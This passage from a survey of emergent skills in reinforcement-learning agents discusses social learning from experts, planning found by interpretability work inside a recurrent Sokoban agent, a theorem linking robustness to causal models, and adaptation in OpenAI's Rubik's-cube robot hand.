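(The labels for the two losses are not consistent. The main text and the caption of the main results credit the prediction loss with beating the experts, while an appendix calls the agents with that loss "aux rec", which sounds like reconstruction. The appendix describes the loss itself as next-state prediction, so the label is probably the mistake.)

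### How far the skill is emergent

Following experts can be considered an emergent skill because the algorithm never trains the learner to reproduce their actions, as imitation learning would. The experts do show the learner what to do, but they act for their own benefit rather than to provide demonstrations.

Still, this skill is much less surprising than box surfing, because Ndousse and colleagues wanted agents to learn from others and designed the penalty and the colours to encourage it. When they removed the penalty, the agents had no reason to rely on the experts and learned to solve the game by themselves. The skill seems to appear only when agents lose enough reward by finding things out alone.

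A more recent experiment was less successful. Ye, Tao and Jaques (2025), in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning*, put agents and experts together in a Minecraft-like game with 22 achievements, such as making a pickaxe. Agents that could not see the experts averaged 15.44 achievements. Those that could see them averaged 14.44, or 15.44 with the auxiliary loss of Ndousse and colleagues, and all these averages are uncertain by more than one achievement. Ye and colleagues conclude that existing social learning methods do not work in their game. They may be right, but the experts averaged only 15.84, so even copying them perfectly would have added less than half an achievement. Agents that do nearly as well alone have as little incentive to watch others as agents that are not penalized for mistakes.

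### New environments, new experts

The transfer tests put agents with frozen policies in unfamiliar environments, each with new experts who could already handle it. The first test used Goal Cycle with four goals instead of three, which raises the number of possible orders from two to six. A random pick after the first goal then loses two thirds of a point on average. The social learners still scored well. The solo learners did poorly, and the original three-goal experts got large negative scores because they kept visiting goals in the wrong order. An imitation learner that copies those experts' recorded actions is unlikely to do better, since it would be copying a policy that fails here.

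Four Rooms was a bigger change. In this 17 by 17 grid, walls hide a single goal, and the reward for reaching it shrinks with time. The original experts did moderately well, but the social learners beat both them and the solo learners. Ndousse and colleagues also tried a 19 by 19 maze in which two extra agents moved at random alongside the experts. The social learners outperformed the baselines there too, so they were not simply following whoever was nearest.

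The agents trained without a penalty are the most useful comparison for judging how much of this result is due to the skill of taking cues. They also trained alongside experts but had no need to follow them, and with four goals they performed about as badly as the original experts. The original experts are a less useful comparison. They were good at three goals and lacked only the habit of taking cues, but they had also followed a different training schedule. The comparison with the solo learners shows little, because they never mastered the original game.

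This is close to a matched comparison, because removing one part of training eliminated both the skill and the successful transfer. The match is imperfect because an agent that was never penalized for mistakes has no reason to avoid wrong goals, which may explain part of its low score. The main transfer scores also average only the best three of five seeds in each condition, so they represent agents that acquired the skill rather than the typical result of training.

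The social learner gets the order of the four goals from experts who have already mastered the new game. It already knows how to follow a blue agent, so it can handle a change that it could not have handled alone. This advantage lasts only while an agent that knows the changed environment is present.

### When the experts leave

Ndousse and colleagues tracked one agent through training and tested it regularly with and without experts. At first it explored by itself. It did well alone with three goals but badly with four, even when four-goal experts were present. After about 500,000 episodes it had come to rely on experts. Its score with four goals and new experts rose, but its score alone in the original three-goal game fell. Without an expert it now avoided exploring, which was safe given the penalty but earned little. Relying on experts therefore made the agent more robust to a change in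 the game but less robust to the absence of experts.

They fixed this by switching, at about the same point in training, from episodes that always had experts to a mixture of 75% solo and 25% social episodes. The agent then kept its ability to play alone while still learning to use experts when they were available. It also did better alone than agents trained only alone, though those agents never got past the first goal. These results come from a single seed, so they are weak evidence for that exact mixture.

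Whether an agent that copies an expert does worse once the expert is gone probably depends on what it learned while copying. Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, using simulations in which they programmed the copying rules. The copying was therefore not emergent, but they could vary the rule and the learner independently. Each learner spent ten episodes in a grid world with an expert and ten without. Under one rule, the learner mixed its own policy with a tendency to move towards the expert. Under the other, it added a bonus to its estimated value of whatever action the expert took in a given square.

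Some of the learners were model-free, meaning they stored only the values of actions. When the expert left, the performance of the model-free learners that had moved towards it collapsed, falling below that of comparable learners that had never had an expert. Model-based learners, which also build a map of how actions lead from one square to another, kept improving under the same rule and overtook all the others. The value bonus remained effective with both kinds of learner. Keßler and colleagues suggest that the model-free followers knew too little about the squares off the expert's route, while the model-based followers could use their map to replan.

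They then repeated the test with two rewards swapped, and again with the starting positions moved. The model-free followers' performance collapsed both times, while the model-based learners recovered from the swap and coped well with the new starting positions. Because all the learners continued to train after the change, these results measure adaptation rather than the robustness of a fixed policy. The results also suggest why the agents in Goal Cycle were so dependent on experts. Those agents also learned to predict the next view, but they used the prediction only to shape the network during training, not to plan.

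### Remembering a demonstration

Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind trained a better follower, one that remembers what it has seen and carries on after the expert has gone. Their paper, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, defines cultural transmission as one agent picking up knowledge from another and retaining it. In their game, GoalCycle3D, the agent must again follow a hidden order, this time visiting at least four coloured spheres in a simulated landscape with hills and obstacles. Either direction around the cycle is correct, so with five spheres a random order is right one time in twelve.

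The main new technique is expert dropout, in which a scripted expert disappears and reappears at random within each training episode. The agent earns more reward if its recurrent state retains the order the expert demonstrated. An attention loss also trains the network to predict where the other player is. Across ten seeds, agents without memory, without an expert or without the attention loss scored zero. Agents trained without dropout learned to follow the expert but didn't remember the order after it disappeared.

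To measure transmission, Bhoopchand and colleagues compare the agent's score with the expert present throughout ($A_{\text{full}}$), present for the first half ($A_{\text{half}}$) and never present ($A_{\text{solo}}$), relative to the expert's own score $E$:

$$\mathrm{CT} = \frac{A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}} - 2A_{\text{solo}}}{2E}$$

The table shows what three idealised agents would get, with their scores as fractions of the expert's.

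| Agent | Expert throughout | Expert for half | No expert | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows but forgets | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows and remembers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Needs no expert | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In a small world without obstacles, the agent went through all three stages. It first followed the expert, then remembered the route, and finally learned to test the possible orders by itself and keep to the one that earned a reward. Agents that never had an expert did not learn to test the orders. Dependence on the expert was temporary here, whereas in Goal Cycle it increased with training.

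The team's strongest agent never became independent of the expert, partly by design. To train it in harder worlds, the team used automatic domain randomisation, which widened the range of tasks whenever CT rose above a threshold. As the table shows, CT is high only when the agent does badly alone, so the curriculum kept the tasks hard enough that the agent still needed an expert. This also makes the copying less emergent, since the curriculum selected for it. The finished agent could not solve the task if the expert never appeared. If the expert left after the first 900 steps, the agent carried on with the task for several more 900-step periods, although its training episodes had lasted only 1,800 steps.

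The agent also coped with many changes in the environment, though its memory of the demonstration was evidently more fragile than its ability to follow. When the expert left halfway through the episode, the agent followed and remembered in most worlds whose size, bumpiness or density of obstacles lay up to 20% outside the training range. It had trained on fewer than six spheres, yet it remembered the simplest six-sphere routes, though it could only follow the more tangled ones. An earlier version of the work, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), describes two further tests. When the terrain and the obstacles both went beyond the training range, the agent could still follow but no longer remember. When noise was added to the expert's movements, which had not been done in training, the agent could remember the route with up to 30% noise and follow with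 up to 50%.

A wrong demonstration is a more serious problem. When the expert visited the spheres in an incorrect order and then left, the agent kept repeating that order, even though it lost a point at each wrong sphere. Bhoopchand and colleagues regard this as goal misgeneralisation and find it unsurprising, because the agent had trained only with near-perfect experts. They propose training with a range of experts, some noisy or with different goals, so that the agent learns when to trust a demonstration. The social learners of Ndousse and colleagues ignored agents that wandered at random, but an expert that is consistently wrong is much harder to tell from a good one.

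It is also unclear whether the agent remembers the order of the spheres or just a path through the landscape, because both would lead to the same behaviour in all these tests. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest, but did not run, an experiment in which the spheres are moved when the expert leaves but their order stays the same. An agent that had stored a path would then walk to the spheres' old positions, while one that had stored the order would not need the expert to come back.

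## A puzzle-solving agent that learned to plan

The model-based learners of Keßler and colleagues could replan when the rewards moved because they were built to keep a map. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent could learn to plan from reward alone, with no map or search procedure built in. Their agent became very good at the puzzle game Sokoban and performed almost as well on puzzles with more boxes than it had trained with. Other researchers have since found plans inside agents of the same design, so in this case the evidence for planning does not rest on behaviour alone.

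### Sokoban and the DRC agent

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so some mistakes are permanent. A box in a corner stays there, and if the corner is not a target, the level is lost. A box pushed into a corridor may cut off the only way to another box. The levels that Guez and colleagues used have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 by 8 squares surrounded by walls.

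The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 point for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. It gets the point for a box immediately, even if the box now blocks the way to the others, so the reward encourages some short-sighted moves.

Planning is an emergent skill here because the agent gets no reward for planning itself. Unlike box surfing, it did not come as a surprise, because Guez and colleagues were looking for it and gave the network time to compute between moves. But the network had to learn how to plan during training. The training was also model-free, meaning the network was never taught to predict what a move would do to the board.

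They called the network a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. An LSTM is a common type of recurrent network, and the convolutional version arranges its memory as a grid, with a set of numbers for each square of the board. It updates each square from that square and its neighbours, and uses the same small block of weights, called a kernel, everywhere on the board. DRC(3,3) stacks three such layers and runs the stack three times before every move:

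$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)$$

Here $i_t$ is the encoded picture of the board, $s_{t-1}$ is the memory from the previous move, and each application of $f$ is one pass through the stack, called a tick.

After a billion training steps, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. I2A, an older agent that does have a learned model of the game and uses it to simulate future moves, solved 84%. A network with the same stacking and repetition but a flat list as its memory solved 74%. The grid-shaped memory, which suits a game played on a grid, therefore seems to have helped a great deal.

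### Reading the plan

Strong play on new levels could come from planning or from a large collection of good rules of thumb. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) therefore examined the memory of a DRC(3,3) agent. They count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

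Their main tool was the linear probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. For each answer $k$ the probe computes a score

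$$l_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers that a layer's memory holds for that square and $w_k$ is a list of learned weights. The answer with the highest score wins. A probe this simple cannot solve the puzzle by itself, and probes that saw the raw board did far worse than those that saw the memory. Access to the neighbouring squares' memory hardly improved the predictions, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square.

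When the predictions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained similar probes on their own DRC(3,3) agent and could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024).

The plans also change before the agent acts on them. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of an episode, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of what it would later do. In one level, the first plan sent a box down a corridor where it would have cut the agent off from another box and target. Within a few ticks the plan had switched to a longer route that left the corridor open. (Bush and colleagues compare such revisions to self-correction in the language model DeepSeek-R1.)

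A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then changed the memory at selected squares:

$$g \leftarrow g + w_k$$

Each edit added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for a direction to the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows success rates for 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size as a control.

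| Edited plan | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | From the probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The agent's own path | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| The path of a box | From the probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| The path of a box | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

These levels were simple and handmade. On difficult standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues found that edits to a box's direction had the intended effect in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked. The edits seemed to fail mostly when they would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end. The network may have been rejecting bad plans, but the edits also left contradictory information on other squares, which could have caused the failures instead.

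### How the search works

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced how the network's weights build a plan. They found that probes were not necessary to read the plan, because many of the memory's channels stand for a direction of movement. Each channel holds one number per square, and a high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right.

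When a level appears, the network starts its search by activating squares next to the boxes and the targets. Kernels then extend these partial routes one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until the two halves of a route meet. The kernels that extend a path straight ahead are stronger than those that turn it, so a path usually turns only when it cannot go straight. Because the same kernels operate on the whole board at once, several routes can grow in parallel.

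Walls produce negative numbers. If a path runs into a wall, the kernels carry these numbers back along the path and erase its last few squares, so another branch can grow. In one level, the researchers forced the numbers at a wall to be positive, and the network planned a route through the wall. When two routes compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The kernels contain part of a model of the game, since they encode that a push moves a box one square in the direction of the push. The network learned this partial model even though it was never trained to predict the next state of the board.

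Whether this counts as search depends on the definition. In their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value, because they could not find a value attached to each plan. The later paper does find competition between routes, but the numbers that determine which route wins do not measure its length. Short routes tend to win because they connect a box to a target sooner. The agent therefore has something like a search with a built-in preference for short routes, and no separate step that calculates the length of each one.

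The 2025 paper also tested what the plan contributes by disabling it. Erasing what 59 path-related channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path-related channels. The agent therefore relies on its plans under normal conditions. Repeating the test on levels with extra boxes would show whether the plans also account for its robustness.

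### More boxes and harder levels

An agent could not get far in Sokoban by memorising moves. An empty 8 by 8 board has about 635,000 ways to place four boxes and as many ways to place four targets, which makes roughly 400 billion combinations even without walls, and the agents trained on only 900,000 levels. A stored sequence of moves is also useless if one wall is in a different place, whereas a procedure that extends routes until they meet can start from any arrangement, with a fifth box adding another starting point.

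Guez and colleagues trained agents on levels with four boxes, then tested them with up to seven on a board of the same size. With seven boxes, DRC(3,3)'s performance fell by 3.5%, and it still solved over 90% of levels. The performance of DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick per move, fell by 18.5%, and it solved fewer than 80%. The published loss for I2A, which has an explicit model of the game, was 34% in the same setup, so such a model did not by itself make an agent robust to more boxes.

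The two DRC agents are the most closely matched, because they trained on the same kind of levels. DRC(1,1) also forms plans. Taufeeque and colleagues found them in their own version of it, though these plans were less accurate about distant moves. The agent with the better plans kept more of its performance, as one would expect if planning helps, but it also had more weights and used about three times as much computation per move.

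Comparing the same two agents helps separate the effect of planning from that of varied training. When both trained on only 10,000 levels, DRC(3,3) did 6.5% worse on new levels than on its training levels, and DRC(1,1) did 33.5% worse. The number of training levels cannot explain that difference. Variety still mattered, since agents trained on 1,000 levels did worse even on those levels, probably because they had fewer easy levels to learn from.

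Bush and colleagues looked inside the agent on levels with five or six boxes and as many targets. In the examples they show, its plans still connect boxes to targets. The agent even formed such plans on boards from which the researchers had removed its own character, although on some of these the plan later faded. These are a few handmade examples rather than solve rates, but they fit the 2019 results well. The agent appears to use the same search here as on ordinary levels.

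Harder levels with four boxes demand longer plans and leave less room for error. Guez and colleagues built a medium set from levels that a DRC(1,1) agent without lasting memory had failed ten times, and a hard set from levels that a DRC(3,3) agent had failed ten times. Their best agents solved 99% of ordinary, 95% of medium and 80% of hard levels. The 80% result came from a deeper network, DRC(9,1), that had trained on medium levels, so it does not measure how well training on ordinary levels transfers to hard ones.

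The 2024 paper by Taufeeque and colleagues gives a better measure. Their DRC(3,3) agent, trained only on the ordinary set, solved 99.3% of ordinary levels and 76.6% of medium ones, a drop of about 23 percentage points. After the same amount of training, a ResNet, a large network without memory, solved 97.9% and 59.4%, a drop of about 39 points. But Bush and colleagues report evidence that a ResNet can also learn to plan in Sokoban, so this is again a comparison between planners.

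### Extra time to think

If the agent searches, it should solve more levels when given extra computation before its first move, and it does. In the 2024 study, forcing the agent to stay idle for six steps raised its solve rate on medium levels by 4.7%, close to the 5% that Guez and colleagues had found. The gain began to shrink after 16 idle steps. On the levels that the agent could solve only with the extra time, it had otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

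Bush and colleagues made the connection with search clearer by building levels in which a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target earns a point but blocks the corridor, which has another box and target at its far end. With a corridor of 2 squares, the agent solved at least half of the levels without any idle steps. With 14 squares, it needed three idle steps to reach that rate. The decoded plans show that the agent builds its route backward from the far end of the corridor, so in a longer corridor it takes more time for the route to conflict with the first push.

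The agent also learned to give itself more time to plan. At the start of a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that its plans improved about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and that forcing it to idle for six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. Circling is arguably a better example of an emergent skill than the planning, since the reward penalises it directly and nobody designed the network to do it. It could also help on levels harder than those in training, because the agent can delay an irreversible move while its plan is poor.

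### Larger boards

The original agent cannot play on a larger board because its final layers accept only a fixed number of squares. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced those layers with probes that read the next move from the memory and work on a board of any size. The probes chose the same move as the original layers about 78% of the time on medium levels. The researchers then tried the modified agent on published collections of levels, without retraining the rest of the network.

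| Size of level | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 10 squares in either direction | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| More than 10 squares in one direction | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| More than 10 squares in both directions | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The largest levels the agent solved had three to four times the area and number of boxes of its training levels, which would be hard to explain without a general procedure. But it failed on most large levels. It also failed on more than half of the levels that were no larger than those in training, so size is not the only reason. The collections probably contain harder puzzles, and the imperfect replacement layers must also have hurt its performance.

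A simpler test isolates the effect of distance by using square boards with one long zigzag path. The agent solved every level up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 upwards, however long it had to think. The larger boards have longer paths but are no more complicated, so the search itself must have a limited range.

The 2025 paper gives a likely explanation, which is that training had apparently tuned the search to be just strong enough for small boards. Multiplying the relevant recurrent weights by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 by 25, and multiplying the kernels that extend plans by 1.4 let it solve a 40 by 40 level. The stronger weights stabilise long paths that would otherwise fade. The procedure could in principle go much further, but researchers who understood the mechanism had to adjust the weights because the agent did not do so itself.

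### Moving walls and changed rules

Extra boxes and larger boards can make a Sokoban puzzle much harder, but they don't change the rules, so they are fairly mild changes for an agent that has learned those rules.

Bush and colleagues also added or removed walls during an episode. The agent had seen walls in hundreds of thousands of arrangements but had never seen one appear or vanish. In all five examples with an added wall, the agent dropped the blocked route and planned another. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the agent updated its plan in three of five examples and kept to the longer route in the other two. They suggest that the agent may treat some plans as finished and stop searching.

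The same unevenness appeared when Balloch made lava safe to cross, and some agents never found the shorter path. Adding a wall introduces negative numbers that break up the planned route, but removing one leaves the old route intact. Because an established route suppresses alternatives, a better one may not develop. Ten handmade examples are too few to estimate how often either outcome occurs.

A change in the rules would be a more demanding test. Suppose a pushed box slid until something stopped it. The kernels would still extend each path as if a push moved the box by one square, so many of the plans would be wrong. The agent would see where the box had stopped and could plan again from there, but it would use the same incorrect rule, and a single slide into a corner would make the level unsolvable. Now suppose the player could push two adjacent boxes at once. The old solutions would still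 work, so the agent would probably perform as well as before, but nothing would prompt it to look for the new shortcuts.

### Robust agents and causal models

An agent that handled all such changes well would seem to need an accurate model of how its world works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) expresses this idea mathematically. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) adopts the earlier paper's definition of an agent and sets out the framework.

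In this framework, a causal influence diagram describes the environment. It is a network of variables in which arrows run from causes to effects, with special variables for the agent's decisions and for its utility, the quantity it should maximise. A distributional shift is an intervention, written σ, that gives some of the variables new probabilities. An agent is a function Γ that takes a shift and returns a policy. It is robustly capable if that policy is the best possible one under every shift:

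$$\Gamma(\sigma) \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma,\pi}[U] \quad \text{for every } \sigma$$

where $U$ is the utility.

The 2024 paper claims that robustness leads to a causal model. An example from Friedl and colleagues shows why this is plausible. An AI system is answering questions about the weather using readings from a weather station when the wind gauge jams at "no wind". A robustly capable system stops relying on the gauge and infers the wind from the other readings. To do this correctly for any fault in any instrument, it has to know how the weather affects each reading, and that knowledge is a causal model.

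This does not imply the converse, that having a causal model makes an agent robust. An agent with a perfect model must still notice what has changed and work out the best response. The definition removes the first problem by giving the agent σ as an input, and Friedl and colleagues remove the second by assuming that all agents use their models optimally. A real agent must solve both problems itself. In the zigzag levels, the DRC agent's model of pushing was just as correct at 16 squares as at 15, but its search could no longer use it.

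The theorem also has a very strong condition, that the agent follows the best possible policy under every shift. The DRC agent does not meet this condition, so the theorem cannot establish that it has a causal model. The evidence for its partial model comes from its weights and from the experiments on its plans. The theorem also implies that an agent without a causal model must do worse than it could under at least one shift, but this alone does not identify the shift or the size of the loss.

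A learned planner's robustness therefore depends on which parts of the world its model covers. The DRC agent's model covers walls, boxes and targets in any position, and the agent copes fairly well when these change. The effect of a push is fixed in its weights, because it was the same in every training level. As with the hide-and-seek agents that rode on boxes, training gave the agent no reason to learn to check whether the rule still held.

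## Robots that adapt through memory during a trial

An agent whose environment behaves differently in every episode has a reason to check how it works, which the Sokoban agent never had. With memory, it can also use what has just happened to adjust. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to handle a cube in simulations with constantly varying physics, then ran it on a real robot hand with its weights frozen. In simulated tests, the network got faster during a trial and partly recovered after a joint stopped working. But such extremely varied training could also have made it robust without any adjustment.

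### Ranges that widen during training

The hand has five fingers and 20 motorised joints. The network uses them to turn the whole cube over (a flip) or to turn its top face by 90 degrees (a rotation). An ordinary solver program computes the moves that solve the puzzle, so the network only learns how to carry them out. It gets reward for bringing the cube closer to the next target and 5 points for reaching it, and it loses 20 points for dropping the cube. It gets no direct reward for finding out how large or slippery the cube is.

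A simulator cannot reproduce a real cube exactly, so the researchers used domain randomisation. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), OpenAI's earlier study of a robot hand turning a plain block, people had chosen the range of each simulator parameter, which took months of tuning. Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice. Their algorithm, automatic domain randomisation (ADR), gives each parameter $\lambda_i$ a lower bound $\phi_i^L$ and an upper bound $\phi_i^H$, and moves the bounds apart as the policy improves:

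1. Set both bounds of every parameter to a value calibrated on the real robot, so that training begins in a single environment.
2. Create a new environment by drawing each parameter at random from between its bounds.
3. About half of the time, fix one randomly chosen parameter at one of its bounds instead. Run the policy there and record how many targets it reaches.
4. When a bound has 240 results, average them. If the average is at least 20 targets, move the bound outwards by 0.02. If it is at most 10, move the bound inwards by 0.02.
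5. Train the policy on the data from all these environments and return to step 2.

The bounds are in the algorithm's own units. For example, a value of $\lambda$ in these units gives a cube of size $x = x_0 e^{0.15\lambda}$, where $x_0$ is the normal size, so a bound of 1 allows cubes about 16% larger than normal. By the end of training, the cubes ranged from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres. This corresponds to bounds near −1 and 1, or about 50 outward steps on each side. Gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared.

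To measure how varied the training has become, the researchers average the logarithm of the widths over all $d$ parameters:

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right)$$

They call this the ADR entropy. If it goes up by 1, the typical range has become about 2.7 times as wide.

Widening the ranges gradually also makes learning faster. On the block task, the researchers trained other policies from scratch with the ranges fixed at four different widths. All of them learned more slowly than a policy trained with ADR, and those with the widest ranges learned the slowest.

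### Results on the real hand

To test the policies on the real cube, the researchers had the hand scramble a solved cube with a fixed sequence of 43 flips and rotations. This is as hard for the hand as solving the cube. Each policy had ten trials, each of which ended when the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one move or completed 50 moves.

| Training | ADR entropy | Mean moves completed | Half the scramble | Full scramble |
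|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, 2 weeks | At most −0.57 | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, 2 weeks | −0.08 | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| ADR, months | 0.47 | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| ADR, months (best policy) | 0.48 | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Best policy, cameras only | 0.48 | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

ADR may not account for all of the increase from 1.8 to 26.8, because the best policy also trained for months on four times as much hardware. The first two policies had the same amount of training, and the difference between their scores is small for ten trials each (standard errors 0.4 and 1.0). The two policies that trained for months had almost the same entropy but scored 17.8 and 26.8, so either something besides the variety of training mattered or the difference is partly luck. The best result also relied on sensors inside the cube that measured the angles of its faces.

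The block task gives better evidence for ADR. Two policies were trained on it for just under 14 days with the same settings, except that one used manually set ranges and the other used ADR. In simulation, the manual policy did slightly better, with 42.5 consecutive successes to the ADR policy's 40.5. On the real hand, the manual policy achieved 2.7 and the ADR policy 13.3. Training on wider ranges therefore seems to have made the policy considerably more robust to errors in the simulated physics. Both policies had memory, so this comparison does not show how the ADR policy handled those errors.

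### Changes in the middle of a trial

A policy can deal with varied physics by handling every cube in the same cautious manner, or by working out during the trial what kind of cube it is holding and adjusting. Akkaya and colleagues argue that their policy adjusts, and they call this emergent meta-learning, or learning to learn. Training sets the network's weights, which then enable it to learn about the current physics by updating its recurrent state. The researchers hypothesise that a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for every environment if there are enough environments, so it learns a general procedure for adjusting.

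The network's ability to identify the physics counts as emergent because no reward term or training target required it. As with the Sokoban agent's planning, though, the researchers were looking for it. They kept a memory in the network because they thought meta-learning would be impossible without one.

Researchers tested for this adaptation in 10,000 simulated trials of up to 50 flips, making one change after the 10th flip and another after the 30th. With no change, the first flip was the slowest, and later flips settled at about 4 seconds each, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than the first.

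| Change | Immediate effect | Later flips |
|---|---|---|
| Memory wiped | Flips took longer but hardly ever failed | Speed recovered |
| All physical parameters resampled | Flips took longer and failed more often | Speed recovered |
| A random joint disabled | Failures jumped | Failures declined, but recovery was incomplete |

Wiping the memory is the most informative of these tests because nothing else changed, so the slowdown must be due to losing what the memory held. Some of the lost information was probably about how the cube was moving, since the network gets no direct readings of velocity, but the network could recover that information within a few steps of 0.08 seconds each. The slowdown was much smaller than the one at the start of a trial, when the cube is also in a random and often awkward position. The improvement of 1.6 seconds therefore overstates how much the network had learned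 about the physics.

The falling failure rate is weaker evidence of adaptation than the rising speed. Trials in difficult environments tend to fail early, leaving the easier ones, so the failure rate would fall even if the policy never adjusted. Akkaya and colleagues avoid this problem when measuring speed by including only trials that reached 50 flips, but they don't correct the failure rates this way.

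When a joint was disabled from the start, the policy improved over all 50 flips but never did as well as with an intact hand. When the joint failed partway through, the policy never performed quite as well as in trials where the joint was disabled from the start. The researchers suggest that the recurrent state may have adapted too strongly to a working hand, or that the policy had less time to learn about the fault. If the joint disabled after the 30th flip was in addition to the one disabled earlier, the hand would also have been more impaired by then.

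The researchers tested the real hand with a rubber glove, straps that tied fingers together, a blanket over the hand and cube, and prods from a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy still managed several flips and rotations each time. They did not quantify these tests, so the loss in performance is unknown.

### Reading the memory

Akkaya and colleagues also trained small networks to predict physical parameters from the recurrent state, much as others later used probes to find plans in the Sokoban agent. Each network predicted whether a parameter was above or below its average, so guessing would be right half of the time. Predictions were no better than guesses at the start of a trial, but within seconds accuracy passed 80% for some parameters, including the size of the Rubik's cube. Accuracy for the cube's mass stayed between 50% and 60%, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns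 the cube slowly.

The researchers then probed the memory of four block-turning policies after 4.8 seconds to predict the size of the block. Accuracy rose from 0.68 to 0.83 as the entropy of training rose from −0.88 to 0.31, which fits the hypothesis that varied training leads to adaptation. However, the first three policies were snapshots of a single run after 0.6, 4.4 and 13.8 days, and the fourth came from a longer and larger run. The policies with more varied training had also had more training, so either could explain the better predictions. The researchers also did not edit the memory to check whether the policies used this information, as others did with the Sokoban agent.

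### How new the changes were

The resampled physics came from the same ranges as the training environments, so the policy could have encountered every value before. The timing of the changes was new, because most parameters had stayed fixed throughout a training episode. The test shows that the policy can revise its estimate of the physics, but not that it can handle physics outside the training ranges.

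The disabled joint is a more interesting case. A joint that cannot move is not on the list of training variations, but some of its close relatives are. Training varied the range of the joints and the force of the motors. It also included a random adversary, a small network with random weights whose commands were mixed with those of the policy:

$$a = (1-\alpha)\,a_{\text{policy}} + \alpha\,a_{\text{adversary}}$$

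The strength α could differ between joints. At α = 1 the policy has no control over a joint, and even at much lower values it has to rely more on the other joints. Training may therefore have included many hands with a few unreliable joints, depending on how far ADR raised α. The joint test probably went beyond the training range, but not far.

Varied training may explain most of the robustness. It may have taught the policy a firm grip that still works after the loss of a joint, with memory adding only a little speed. To separate the two effects, researchers could train policies with and without memory on the same varied environments, and others on a single environment, using several seeds for each of the four groups. They could then test all the groups on the same changes.

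### The same training without memory

OpenAI's 2018 study of the block task contains three of these four conditions. The figures are mean consecutive successes on the real hand.

| Training | With memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters varied | 18.8 | 4.7 |
| Nothing varied | 1.1 | Not reported |

The table shows a large drop in score when either variety or memory is removed, but the evidence is stronger for variety. The loss from removing variety is well supported because the researchers alternated trials of the policies with and without it on the same robot. They tested the policy without memory at a different time, and the state of the robot matters a great deal. When Akkaya and colleagues rebuilt the hand and its surroundings in 2019 and reran the policy that had scored 18.8, it scored 4.0. A change in hardware can therefore produce a drop as large as the one that seems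 to come from removing memory.

The simulated results are more convincing. When nothing in the simulation was varied, policies with and without memory learned equally well and equally fast. When everything was varied, the policy with memory did better, although the study reports only one seed of each. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* takes this as a sign that the memoryless policy fails because it cannot adapt. Memory could also have helped by averaging out noise in the observations, which was one of the things varied.

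Memory also helped another robot in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017), which compared policies trained on the same varied physics. A memoryless policy did better than one trained without variation but was still unreliable. A policy with recurrent memory and one that received its last eight observations and actions did about equally well in simulation, but the recurrent policy did better on the real robot.

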